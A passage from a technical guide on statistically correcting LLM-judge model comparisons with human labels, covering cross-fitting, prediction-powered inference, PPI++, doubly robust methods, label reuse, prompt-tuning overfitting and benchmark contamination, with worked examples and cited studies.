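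Here $j$ runs over the unlabelled items and $I_k$ is the set of labelled items in fold $k$. Each labelled item gets its score from the one version that did not train on it. Each unlabelled item gets a score from all $K$ versions, and the formula averages them. With ten folds and a fine-tuned judge, the evaluator must train ten judges and run all of them on every unlabelled answer. Fitting only a calibration map takes much less compute, because the language model scores each answer once and only the map changes between folds.

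The folds must consist of whole items. If A's answer to a prompt were in the training data and B's answer to it were held out, the judge would have trained on one of the two answers used to compute $D_i$.

Correcting each model's average score separately and then subtracting gives the same estimate, as long as both corrections use the same folds. The two corrected averages share items and are therefore correlated, so the standard error of their difference has to account for their covariance. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) derives the full covariance matrix $V$ of the corrected averages for any number of models. The variance of the difference between models A and B is proportional to $V_{AA} + V_{BB} - 2V_{AB}$. Working with $D_i$ from the start gives the same result without the matrix.

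### Why the estimate is unbiased for any judge

Assume that the evaluator picks the labelled items at random. Take the judge version fitted without fold $k$, and let $m_k$ be its expected difference on a new item. The unlabelled items and the items in fold $k$ are all new to this version, and random labelling makes both groups samples from the same population. Its average difference on the unlabelled items therefore has expected value $m_k$, and the average gap on fold $k$ has expected value $\theta - m_k$. These add up to $\theta$ whatever $m_k$ is, so

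$$E[\hat\theta] = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}E\left[m_k + (\theta - m_k)\right] = \theta.$$

Without the folds, the judge would have trained on the items used to correct it, and its expected difference on them would no longer be $m_k$. Without random labelling, the judge's average could differ between the labelled and unlabelled items for reasons other than chance. The proof doesn't assume that the judge is accurate, so the estimate would be unbiased at any sample size even if the judge scored A higher on every item or produced random numbers.

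Double machine learning leads to the same conclusion. Random labelling makes the second-order bias zero, so the judge does not have to converge at $n^{-1/4}$ or any other rate. Besides an unbiased estimate, a valid interval requires the fitted versions of the judge to converge to the same judge as $n$ grows, though that judge need not be accurate.

### A worked example

Consider a constructed comparison with 2,000 items, graded right or wrong. The evaluator picks 200 at random and obtains reference labels for both models' answers, 400 labels in all. (Calibrating the judge on one model's answers alone would halve that cost, as Fiedler points out, but it would require the judge to make similar errors on both models.) After cross-fitting, the evaluator has these figures:

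| Quantity | Items | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge difference | 1,800 unlabelled | +0.060 | 0.45 |
| Judge difference, out of fold | 200 labelled | +0.070 | 0.45 |
| Reference difference | 200 labelled | +0.030 | 0.60 |
| Gap (reference minus judge) | 200 labelled | −0.040 | 0.50 |

The corrected estimate is $0.060 - 0.040 = 0.020$, a lead of 2 percentage points for A. Its two parts come from different items, so if we treat the fitted judge as fixed, their variances add:

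$$\sqrt{\frac{0.50^2}{200} + \frac{0.45^2}{1800}} \approx 0.037.$$

The evaluator could report any of three 95% intervals:

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (judge scores only) | 0.060 | 0.011 | [0.039, 0.081] |
| Corrected | 0.020 | 0.037 | [−0.052, 0.092] |
| Label-only | 0.030 | 0.042 | [−0.053, 0.113] |

The naive interval puts A ahead by about 4 to 8 points. The other two intervals include zero, so they don't establish which model is better. The naive interval is narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty about the judge's bias. That uncertainty comes from the 200 gaps and accounts for 92% of the variance of the corrected estimate. Even with unlimited judge scores, the corrected interval would extend about 0.069 on either side of the estimate.

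The corrected estimate is also lower than the label-only one, 0.020 against 0.030. We can see why by rearranging the formula:

$$\hat\theta = 0.030 + (0.060 - 0.070).$$

A's lead in the judge's scores was larger on the labelled items than on the rest. This suggests that the random draw favoured A slightly, so the estimator lowers the label-only figure by 0.010.

### Prediction-powered inference and the weight λ

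Survey statisticians have long used this kind of correction. Song and colleagues identify the basic version as the "difference estimator" of survey sampling, which combines an easily obtained prediction for everyone with careful measurements of a few. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, brought the idea to machine learning, where the predictions come from a black box whose errors follow no known pattern. They call the judge's average error the "rectifier", and they extend the method from averages to medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients. For an average, their interval has the same form as the corrected interval in the example, but their theory assumes a predictor fixed beforehand.

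The basic method can also give a wider interval than the labels alone. By Song and colleagues' algebra, when labelled items are a small share of the total, the correction reduces the variance only if

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat D) < 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(D, \hat D).$$

A judge that produces random numbers has a covariance of zero and fails this test. The estimate that uses it is unbiased but noisier than the label-only estimate.

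Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, deal with this by adding a weight $\lambda$ to the judge's contribution:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar D_{\text{lab}} + \lambda\left(\bar{\hat D}_{\text{unlab}} - \bar{\hat D}_{\text{lab}}\right),$$

where the bars denote averages over the labelled or unlabelled items. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the label-only estimate and $\lambda = 1$ gives the basic correction. Any fixed $\lambda$ leaves the estimate unbiased, because the two judge averages have the same expected value. The weight with the smallest variance is

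$$\lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(D, \hat D)}{(1 + n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat D)}.$$

In the worked example, the three standard deviations imply a covariance of about 0.156, which makes $\lambda^*$ about 0.69. The tuned estimate is 0.023, with an interval of [−0.046, 0.093], which is only about 4% narrower than the interval with $\lambda = 1$. Tuning matters more when the judge is worse. In one of their simulations, each prediction was the true outcome plus random noise, and the outcomes had a variance of 1. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the best weight is close to 1 and the tuned method behaved like the basic one. With noise of standard deviation 2, the best weight is about 0.2 and the tuned method behaved much like the label-only estimate. At noise levels between these, the tuned method clearly outperformed both the basic method and the label-only estimate.

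In practice the evaluator has to estimate $\lambda$, usually from the same labels. The estimated difference is then no longer exactly unbiased, although the bias vanishes in large samples. Choosing the weight for each fold from the labels in the other folds would remove the bias entirely, by the same argument as for the judge.

The theoretical result that a tuned correction is never worse than the labels alone also holds only in large samples. On the real ratings in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, the tuned and cross-fitted intervals for the average rating were 1% to 10% wider than the label-only intervals. The LLM judges predicted the ratings no better than a simple method based on word frequencies in the answers. An evaluator can compute both intervals to see whether the corrected one is wider, but choosing the narrower one afterward would use the labels again in a way that the standard error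 does not account for.

### Cross-prediction

The estimator at the start of this section applies Zrnic and Candès's cross-prediction to paired differences. Each label helps fit $K-1$ of the $K$ judge versions and correct the remaining one.

They tested the method by estimating the share of the Amazon rainforest lost between 2000 and 2015, using 3,192 locations with satellite images and careful labels. In each of 100 trials, they kept the labels for 319, 638 or 957 locations, hid the rest, and used the kept labels to tune a predictor of forest cover with ten folds. Cross-prediction's intervals had the intended 90% coverage. They were narrower than both those from the labels alone and those from prediction-powered inference with a tenth of the labels set aside for tuning.

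Zrnic and Candès also tried two shortcuts on the same data. One kept the folds but omitted the correction term, which greatly reduced coverage. The other kept the correction but used the same labels for training and correction, which reduced coverage less, and the loss shrank as the number of labels grew. Both shortcuts gave narrower intervals than cross-prediction, so judging the methods by width alone would have favored them.

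A simulation with 100 labels and 10,000 unlabelled points shows when the method is worth using. The table gives the standard deviation of the lower end of a 90% interval across repeated samples, so smaller numbers mean more stable conclusions. The columns differ in how much of the outcome's variation the predictor's inputs could explain.

| Method | None | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-prediction | 0.269 | 0.177 | 0.059 |
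| Half the labels set aside for training | 0.384 | 0.275 | 0.105 |
| Labels only | 0.212 | 0.191 | 0.214 |

Cross-prediction was more stable than a single split in every column. But when the inputs were useless, using the labels alone was the most stable, because predictions could only add noise.

Their experiment on galaxy images most closely resembles fine-tuning a judge. They retrained every layer of an image-recognition network on human labels and estimated the share of spiral galaxies among 167,434 images. With just three folds, cross-prediction had satisfactory coverage and the narrowest intervals of the three methods. But it used at least 10,000 labels, and few evaluators have nearly that many.

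### The most precise correction

How far can an evaluator improve on a single weight? Chen and colleagues answer this with the efficient influence function, a formula from semiparametric statistics. An influence function describes how much each observation contributes to an estimator's error, and the efficient one has the smallest variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach in large samples. In the notation for paired differences it is

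$$\phi_i = \mu(\hat D_i) - \theta + \frac{S_i}{\pi}\left(D_i - \mu(\hat D_i)\right), \qquad \mu(d) = E[D \mid \hat D = d].$$

Here $S_i$ is 1 if item $i$ has reference labels and 0 if not, and $\pi$ is the probability that an item is labelled. The function $\mu$ is the ideal calibration map, which gives the average reference difference among items with a given judge difference. The formula has the same structure as AIPW.

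The earlier methods correspond to different guesses at $\mu$. Basic prediction-powered inference uses the judge's score unchanged, so $\mu(d) = d$. PPI++ uses a straight line with slope $\lambda$. Chen and colleagues prove that a straight line is as good as any other map when both the judge and the reference give a single yes-or-no verdict, because any two points lie on a line. A paired difference between two right-or-wrong grades takes three values, −1, 0 and 1, so a line may not be enough. Suppose A's true lead averages 0.5 where the judge scores A higher, 0.1 where it scores the models equally and −0.1 where it scores B higher. No straight line passes through those three points. An evaluator could instead estimate each average from the other folds and use these estimates in place of the judge's scores. The choice of map affects only precision, because the correction term keeps the estimate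 centred on $\theta$ whichever map is used.

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. Claude Opus 4 faced Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B in 414 to 494 comparisons each. The researchers estimated Claude's win rate $w$, which is equivalent to a paired difference of $2w - 1$ when there are no ties. Based on all the votes, $w$ was 52.3% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 49.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 45.1% against Qwen3-235B. Two off-the-shelf judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, also picked winners. For each of 1,000 random splits, the researchers kept 10% of the human votes as labels and computed 90% intervals.

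| Method | Coverage | Average width of interval |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | from 0% to nearly 100% | not comparable |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | slightly above 90% | 0.35–0.44 |
| PPI++ and efficient estimator | about 90% | 0.27–0.30 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 0.76–0.96 |

The naive interval missed the true win rate in every split for three of the six combinations of judge and opponent. It did well for GPT-5.2 on Gemini 2.5 Pro only because the judge's errors in the two directions cancelled. The Rogan–Gladen method estimates the judge's error rates and uses them to solve for the true win rate, which involves dividing by Youden's J. The judges' J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, and dividing by 0.14 multiplies any noise by about seven.

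This is good evidence for the correction term, but both judges were fixed in advance, so the experiment doesn't test cross-fitting. It also doesn't show a gain in precision, because the judges were too weak to add much information to the human votes. With 41 to 49 labels, an interval based on the labels alone would be about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, slightly narrower than the best corrected intervals.

*Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) builds a cross-fitted estimator for ranking many models from comparisons like these. In its statistical model, judge comparisons alone cannot determine how far apart the models are, because the judges' verdicts would look the same if all the gaps in human preference were twice as large and the judges were half as sensitive to them. Human comparisons are needed to distinguish these two cases.

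### When some items are more likely to get labels

An evaluator may not want every item to have the same chance of labels. It can make sense to spend more of them on hard prompts, or on items where the judge seems unsure. The estimate remains unbiased if the evaluator records each item's probability $\pi_i$ of getting labels and weights the gaps accordingly. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, use this form for text annotation, and for a paired difference it becomes

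$$\hat\theta_\pi = \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N}\left[\hat D_i + \frac{S_i}{\pi_i}\left(D_i - \hat D_i\right)\right].$$

To cross-fit this version, the evaluator puts every item, labelled or not, in a fold and takes $\hat D_i$ from the judge fitted without item $i$'s fold. Given that judge, $S_i$ has expected value $\pi_i$, so the expected value of the bracket is $\hat D_i + (D_i - \hat D_i) = D_i$, however poor the judge is.

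Suppose 200 of the 2,000 items are hard, and the evaluator labels half of them, along with one in eighteen of the 1,800 easy items. This gives about 100 labels for each group. If the judge overrates A by 0.10 on hard items and makes no average error on easy ones, its mean error over all 2,000 items is 0.01. The unweighted average over the labelled items is 0.05, so correcting by that amount would subtract 0.04 too much from A's lead. With the weights, each labelled hard item counts twice and each labelled easy item 18 times, and the average is 0.01.

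The labelling probabilities can depend on anything the evaluator knows before labelling, including a preliminary judge's scores, but every item must have some chance of being labelled. If the evaluator never labels answers above a certain length, there are no labels to correct the judge's errors on those answers. Very small probabilities also make the estimate unstable, as propensity scores near zero do.

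When all the probabilities are equal, the formula reduces to PPI++ with $\lambda = 1/(1 + n/N)$. In the worked example this weight is 0.9, and the estimate changes from 0.020 to 0.021 because the first term now averages over all the items instead of only the unlabelled ones. Song and colleagues say this choice hardly matters with random labelling, but with unequal probabilities they recommend averaging over all items, which is simpler and usually more precise.

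Wang and Li's main finding, which bears on the choice of $\hat D_i$, is that asking a language model for a probability for each category, instead of one verdict, reduces the error of the corrected estimates. They tested this with three language models, estimating regression coefficients on three collections of text. Using probabilities reduced the error in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 3.4% to 20.8% with the direct correction and by 0.6% to 4.1% with a cross-fitted map learned from the labels. An evaluator grading answers right or wrong could likewise set $\hat D_i$ to the difference between the judge's probabilities that each model's answer is correct, which would distinguish a narrow call from a confident one.

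### When the evaluator must estimate the probabilities

Sometimes nobody knows the labelling probabilities. Human raters skip offensive answers or drop out halfway, or the labelled conversations come from paid testers while the evaluator wants to know about ordinary users. The evaluator then has to estimate a probability $\hat\pi_i$ for each item, and an error in it leaves a bias of

$$E\left[\frac{(\hat D_i - D_i)(\hat\pi_i - \pi_i)}{\hat\pi_i}\right].$$

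As in double machine learning, the bias depends on the product of two errors, here the judge's error and the relative error in the estimated labelling probability. If the judge overrates A by 0.10 on coding prompts, and the evaluator estimates the labelling probability for those prompts as 0.12 when it is really 0.10, the bias on them is about 0.017 (0.10 × 0.02/0.12). The judge's accuracy therefore affects the interval's validity as well as its width.

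*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse et al., 2025) develops the cross-fitted estimator for this case. One learner predicts human ratings from inputs that include the judge's score. A second learns weights that make the labelled sample resemble the target population. The interval is valid if the two learners' errors meet the product-rate condition with $N$, the number of unlabelled items, in place of $n$.

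They tested it on average ratings of a single system, varying the judge's quality, the number of raters who dropped out and the mismatch between the labelled and target populations. The first dataset was wholly synthetic. The second, PRISM, had real conversations but ratings from GPT-5 instead of humans. The third, DICES, had human safety ratings. The table gives the average coverage of 95% intervals.

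| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPI++ | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Flexible calibration, assuming random labels | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Doubly robust, weights from two separate models | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

PPI++ failed almost completely because its correction came from an unrepresentative sample. The doubly robust method did far better, but only with a good way of learning the weights. The method in the third row estimates the population mismatch and the dropout separately and divides one by the other, which is unstable when the inputs describe whole conversations. On DICES, this method did worse than assuming random labels, and even the best method fell short of 95% coverage.

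All of these methods work only if the evaluator has recorded whatever makes labelled items different from unlabelled ones. If raters skip an answer because of how bad they find it, and nothing on record predicts their reaction, no estimated weight can correct for the skipped answers. Song and colleagues found that every method gave biased estimates in that situation, including the one that used only human labels.

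## Reusing labelled items to build the judge

Cross-fitting multiplies the work of building a judge by the number of folds. Without it, an evaluator fits one judge to all the labels and then measures its errors on the same items. The harm from this reuse depends on how closely the judge can fit the labels, and it is almost zero for the simplest calibration maps.

### Gaps that average zero

Suppose the judge itself is fixed and the evaluator only fits a straight-line calibration map to the labelled differences. Least squares chooses the intercept $a$ and slope $b$ that minimise

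$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(D_i - a - b\hat D_i\right)^2.$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $a$ is zero:

$$-2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(D_i - a - b\hat D_i\right) = 0.$$

The sum is the total gap between the reference differences and the calibrated ones, so the average gap on these items is exactly zero, however bad the judge is. Any correction term computed from that average is also zero.

Isotonic regression, which fits the best map that never decreases, has the same property. The map is a step function, and each step's height is the average reference label of the items on it, so the gaps on each step sum to zero. Suppose humans graded four answers with judge scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 as wrong, right, wrong and right. The map can't go down between the second and third answers, so it puts them on the same step, and the four fitted values are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The gaps are 0, 0.5,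 −0.5 and 0, and the first and last are zero only because each of those answers is alone on its step.

For a paired difference, the correction is zero if the evaluator fits the map to the differences or fits a separate map to each model's answers. If the evaluator fits a single map to both models' answers together, the gaps average zero over all the answers, but the correction may not be zero, because model A's gaps could average +0.02 and model B's −0.02.

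A correction of zero sounds fatal, but for a straight line it isn't. Solving for the intercept and averaging the fitted line over the unlabelled items gives

$$\bar D_{\text{lab}} + b\left(\bar{\hat D}_{\text{unlab}} - \bar{\hat D}_{\text{lab}}\right),$$

which is the PPI++ formula with $b$ in place of $\lambda$. The intercept has already done the correcting. van der Laan and van der Laan (2026), in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, prove that linear and isotonic calibration of a fixed judge both give valid intervals in large samples without any splitting.

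### What a flexible judge does to the interval

Reusing labelled items can bias the estimate when the judge is more flexible. For any judge fitted to the labels, the corrected estimate equals the label-only average plus the judge's average on the unlabelled items minus its average on the labelled ones. The label-only average is unbiased, so the bias from reuse is the expected difference between the judge's average on new items and its average on its own training items. Van der Laan and van der Laan derive essentially this expression for calibration maps. If the judge has memorised the labels, the bias equals its mean error on new items.

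Reuse also makes the standard error too small, because the evaluator computes it from the spread of the gaps. In an ordinary regression with $p$ coefficients and $n$ labelled items, the gaps vary less on the training items than on new ones. With normally distributed predictors, their standard deviation on the training items is roughly $1 - p/n$ times that on new items. With 200 labelled items, the measured spread is therefore about 1% too small for a line with two coefficients, and about half its real size for a regression with 100 coefficients.

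Suppose the evaluator in the earlier comparison, with 200 labelled and 1,800 unlabelled items, fits one flexible judge to all 200 labels. The judge's average difference on the unlabelled items is still 0.060.

| Quantity | Out of fold | In sample |
|---|---|---|
| Judge difference, labelled items | +0.070 | +0.040 |
| Average gap | −0.040 | −0.010 |
| Standard deviation of the gaps | 0.50 | 0.25 |
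| Corrected estimate | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| Standard error | 0.037 | 0.021 |
| 95% interval | [−0.052, 0.092] | [0.010, 0.090] |

Unlike the out-of-fold interval, the in-sample interval excludes zero, which would make A the winner. The estimate moved because fitting pulled the judge's scores on the labelled items towards their labels, in which A led by 0.030. A's lead in the judge's scores was then 0.040 on those items and 0.060 on the rest. The estimator added the 0.020 difference to A's lead, as if the labelled items had been unfavourable to A by chance. With out-of-fold scores, it subtracted 0.010.

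Song and colleagues measured the loss of coverage on real house-price data. They trained boosted trees to predict the price and used the predictions to estimate four regression coefficients, with 1,000 labels for the correction. The intervals were meant to have 90% coverage. When the trees had trained on 1,000 other labels, the PPI++ intervals covered the true coefficients 88% to 95% of the time. When the trees had also trained on the correction labels, coverage fell to 47%, 51% and 54% for three coefficients and was 88% for the fourth. The intervals were about a third as wide as those from the labels alone.

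The harm depended on the reused labels' share of the training data. With 23,000 other labels in the training set, the same reuse left coverage at 91% to 93%, presumably because no single reused item influenced the trees much. A judge fine-tuned on a large outside collection of ratings plus a few hundred of the evaluator's own is probably safer than one tuned on those few hundred alone. But a large language model can memorise individual examples even in a big training set, so the evaluator shouldn't assume without checking that the extra data makes reuse safe.

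### What to refit inside each fold

To score the items in a fold, the evaluator needs a judge that no label in that fold has influenced. Song and colleagues extend this to every stage of building the predictor, including preprocessing, the choice of input variables and the tuning of settings. For a language-model judge, the main steps are these:

| Step | Problem if done once with all labels | What to do for each fold |
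|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The judge can memorise the labels | Train a new copy from the same starting weights |
| Calibration | The gaps average zero | Fit the map to labels from the other folds |
| Automatic prompt search | The search keeps wording that suits these items by chance | Rerun the whole search, including the rule for when to stop |
| Few-shot examples | The prompt contains labels of items that the judge will score | Take examples from the other folds |
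| Choice of judge | The chosen judge's errors look too small | Compare the candidates on the other folds |
| Threshold | The cut-off suits these items by chance | Set the cut-off on the other folds |

One shortcut for calibration is to cross-fit the judge, pool the out-of-fold scores and fit a single calibration map to all of them. van der Laan and van der Laan point out that this map still uses every label, and *Doubly robust inference via calibration* (2024) proves that isotonic calibration of pooled out-of-fold predictions again makes the gaps average zero. The estimate is then no longer exactly unbiased, though the harm is small with a simple map and many labels. Using different random folds for the two steps causes a similar problem, because an item's label can still influence its calibrated score through a judge trained on that item. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) avoids this by assigning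 each item to a fold with a fixed function of its identifier and using the same folds at every stage.

Prompt search is easy to repeat because a program does it. *PromptOps* (2026), a system for maintaining deployed judges, has five such programs, including GEPA, which rewrites prompts, and two that select worked examples. With five folds, the evaluator runs the search five times and will probably get five different prompts. The search may even select different judge models for different folds. Neither is a problem, because each labelled item still gets its score from a judge built without its label. *PromptOps* also recalibrates a judge repeatedly as its performance drifts, so labels from earlier rounds count as training data too.

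Running every version of the judge on every unlabelled answer can take a lot of computation. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) allows the evaluator to score the unlabelled items with a single predictor fitted to all the labels instead. The evaluator then measures the error of the fold versions but uses it to correct the scores of the full version. If the fold versions overrate A by 0.040 on average and the full version by 0.036, the estimate comes out 0.004 too low. This error is small next to a standard error of 0.037, but it means the estimate is no longer exactly unbiased.

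*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes a judge developed with 30 labelled items, 20 as a source of few-shot examples and 10 for checking. Agreement on those ten rose from 0.80 to 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The split kept the items used for examples out of the check, but it left very few items to check against. With cross-fitting, all 30 could have been used for both examples and checking.

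### Choosing the judge with the smallest measured bias

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, a guide for economists, suggest using one validation sample both to pick the model and prompt with the smallest estimated bias and then to correct the remaining bias. They argue that the correction also limits p-hacking, since every prompt gives an estimate of the same quantity once its bias is removed. That is true of each prompt taken separately, but picking one by its bias measured with the same sample partly undoes the correction.

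Suppose ten prompts all overrate A by 0.04, and chance moves the average gap measured for each by about 0.035. For the prompt with the measured gap closest to zero, chance has cancelled most of the 0.04, so correcting with that gap leaves A's lead nearly 0.04 too high. This example assumes that the chance errors are independent across prompts. In practice, prompts scored on the same items tend to have similar errors, which makes the effect smaller. The effect also shrinks with more labels if one prompt is less biased than the others, because the evaluator would then pick that prompt in almost every sample. Choosing the prompt separately for each fold avoids the problem in either case.

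### A rubric rewritten by hand

A program can be refitted without the labels in a fold, but a person who has seen those labels can't forget them. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) gives an example in which a model rates how specific students' study goals are. On ten conversations, its agreement with expert ratings was 0.222, where 1 is perfect. The model had given credit for goals being measurable and actionable, which are separate qualities in the rubric. After several revisions of the prompt, agreement reached 0.894.

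The revisions probably improved the prompt, but anyone who has read the disagreements will be influenced by them when writing every later version. Refitting this step by fold would require a separate person for each fold, who had never seen the labels in it, and few evaluators will arrange that. A chatbot that has read the disagreements and suggests the edits creates the same problem, unless the evaluator can restart it without them and repeat the same procedure for each fold. The practical remedy is for the evaluator to freeze the rubric, label a new random sample of items as a holdout, and compute the correction from those labels alone. If the evaluator then reads the new disagreements and edits the rubric again, the holdout has become training data.

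Fang and colleagues recommend dividing the labels into three parts: 10–20% for freely revising prompts, 40–60% for comparing a fixed list of candidates, and the remaining 20–30% for measuring the winner's agreement with the labels. Keeping the last part separate protects the agreement estimate from bias due to revising prompts and choosing a winner, but it leaves only 40 to 60 of 200 labels for that estimate.

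### Does it matter if only the prompt changes?

In nested cross-validation, researchers use inner folds to choose a model's settings and outer folds to test the resulting model. Fang and colleagues argue that this helps less with prompts than with ordinary machine learning. The language model's weights stay the same, so a prompt gives an item the same score whichever fold the item is in, as long as the model's output isn't random.

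They are right about a prompt written before anyone saw the labels, and an evaluator with such a prompt needs no folds. But once labels influence the choice of prompt, the choice depends on which fold the search leaves out. Suppose one prompt looks best only because it happens to suit the items in fold 1. A search that leaves out fold 1 doesn't benefit from that luck, so the gaps on fold 1 are a fair measure of whichever prompt it selects. Fang and colleagues themselves warn about this kind of luck, which statisticians call the winner's curse, and say that it doesn't depend on training a model.

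Their argument is stronger for annotation, the task they have in mind, than for comparing models. A social scientist who will annotate a million texts with one prompt needs to know how good that prompt is, and can't learn that from five searches that produce five prompts. An evaluator comparing two models doesn't need a single best prompt.

### How much tuned prompts overfit

Small tuning sets are the clearest danger. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two sets of prompts for checking whether a source supports a claim each got 16 of 24 development examples right. On 120 new examples, their scores differed by 8.3 percentage points. With 24 examples, the standard error of each score is almost 10 points, so the development set was unlikely to reveal the difference.

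*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports a larger drop. A judge of code quality, tuned on 15 software directories, matched the reference scores exactly on 80% of them but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If its scores on the original 15 didn't change, it matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Some of the drop could come from a change in labels, because human engineers scored the 15 and a model calibrated to their scores labelled the other 39.

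A better-controlled case comes from Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* They wanted a judge to rate, from 1 to 5, how faithfully generated sentences reported the facts given to a model. They labelled 540 outputs by hand and repeatedly revised the judge's prompt while running it on DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview. Then they tried the final prompt on several judges, using both the 540 tuning items and 108 held-out items chosen in the same way. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large disagreements more, came out as follows:

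| Judge | Tuning items | Held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning effort | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.744 | 0.739 |

Only DeepSeek, whose mistakes had guided the revisions, did much worse on the held-out items. Its rate of exact matches fell from 54.8% to 48.1%. If the held-out items had been harder, the other judges should have done worse too. Kochelka and colleagues take the drop as a sign of overfitting, which seems the most likely explanation. But with only 108 items, the drop is about 1.3 standard errors and could be due to chance.

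Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test with GEPA in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. Their judges checked AI-written clinical notes for missing facts, and the researchers measured how often a judge scored a flawed note below its correct version. GEPA learned from 45 consultations and kept or rejected each new prompt based on its results on another 20. The researchers had set aside 47 more before the search began and used them once, at the end.

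For a judge that checked one fact at a time, the accepted prompt gained 5.2 points on the 20 consultations. On the 47 held-out consultations, it scored 2.3 points below the original prompt, with an interval from −7.4 to +2.7. For a judge that read the whole note at once, the held-out gain was 0.4 points, far less than the variation in a single run of the original prompt. The 5.2-point gain was never convincing, since it came from 8 wins and 3 losses (p = 0.23). An evaluator who computed the correction on those 20 consultations would still have used gaps that the search had helped to select.

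Prompt search may still be useful despite these failures, because Fox and colleagues ran their searches with judges that had almost no room to reason. An earlier search had produced a prompt telling the judge to list every fact in the consultation and check each one. With that prompt, the judge scored 54.6% on held-out missing facts without room to reason and 66.9% with it, where chance is 50%.

All of this evidence concerns agreement or detection, so it doesn't show how far prompt tuning lowers the coverage of a corrected interval. Song and colleagues' boosted trees are probably closer to a judge fine-tuned on a few hundred labels than to one with a new prompt. But it would be rash to assume that the loss of coverage is small when a search tries hundreds of prompts on 20 or 30 items.

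### Labels that the judge saw before the study

A language model used as a judge may also have learned from the benchmark during pretraining. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites a 2023 audit in which more than 16% of MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, showed signs of having been in Llama 2's training data. A 2024 audit found figures as high as 91.8% for some multilingual benchmarks.

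One test for memorisation is to give a model the start of a text and see whether it can produce the rest. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of each of 10,000 descriptions of bills in the US Congress, and it completed 344 of them word for word. It still completed 330 when told to ignore anything after the bill's date. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) ran a similar test with eleven judges on two public collections of student essays and found no sign of memorisation in any of the 22 pairings of judge and collection. But a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it. The essay test also didn't check whether the judges had seen the human scores, which matters most for the correction.

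A short derivation shows when such exposure biases a comparison. Models A and B have usually just written their answers, so the judge can't have seen ratings of them, but it may have seen the benchmark's answer key. Let $p_L$ and $p_U$ be the shares of labelled and unlabelled items whose key was in the judge's training data. Let the judge's mean error in A's lead be $b_1$ on items it had seen and $b_0$ on the others, and assume that both errors and the true lead $\theta$ are the same in the labelled and unlabelled sets. The judge's average on the unlabelled items then has expected value $\theta + p_U b_1 + (1-p_U)b_0$, and the correction has expected value $-p_L b_1 - (1-p_L)b_0$. Adding them gives

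$$E[\hat\theta] = \theta + (p_U - p_L)(b_1 - b_0).$$

If the two shares are equal, the bias is zero, even if the judge has seen the entire benchmark. Exposure may then help, because a judge that has seen the answers makes smaller errors and gives a narrower interval. Problems arise when a benchmark has published the answers to its development questions but not to its test questions, and the evaluator uses the first group as the labelled set and the second as the unlabelled set. Then $p_L$ is 1 and $p_U$ is 0. A judge that overrates A by 0.04 on unfamiliar items and makes no average error on familiar ones will show no gap on the labelled items, and the estimate will be 0.04 too high.

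Cross-fitting can't fix this, because every fold's judge starts from the same pretrained model. Drawing the labelled items at random from the whole pool makes the two shares equal on average. An evaluator who can only use the published answers could instead choose a judge whose weights were released before those answers.

Ludwig and colleagues have a related condition, "no training leakage", for researchers who want to know how well a language model predicts something from text. In slightly simplified notation it is

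$$E\left[\sum_r S_r\left(\frac{P(T_r \mid S_r = 1)}{P(T_r)} - 1\right)\ell_r\right] = 0.$$

Here $S_r$ is 1 if the researcher's sample includes text $r$, $T_r$ records whether the model's training data included it, and $\ell_r$ is the model's prediction error on it. The fraction is the probability of the text's training status given that the researcher sampled it, divided by the probability without that information. The condition holds if being in the sample is independent of being in the training data, or if any dependence between the two is unrelated to the model's prediction error. Sampling at random from a known collection satisfies it, as does using texts written after the model's release.

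Both conditions multiply a difference in exposure by a difference in performance. Ludwig and colleagues compare the researcher's sample with the population the researcher wants to learn about, while the correction for a judge depends only on how labelled items compare with unlabelled ones. Suppose a judge saw all of an old benchmark, and the evaluator labels 200 of its items at random. The correction for that benchmark is sound. But the judge's measured accuracy there would be a poor guide to its accuracy on next year's questions, and an evaluator who applied the same correction to them would have a leakage problem.

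## Standard errors after cross-fitting

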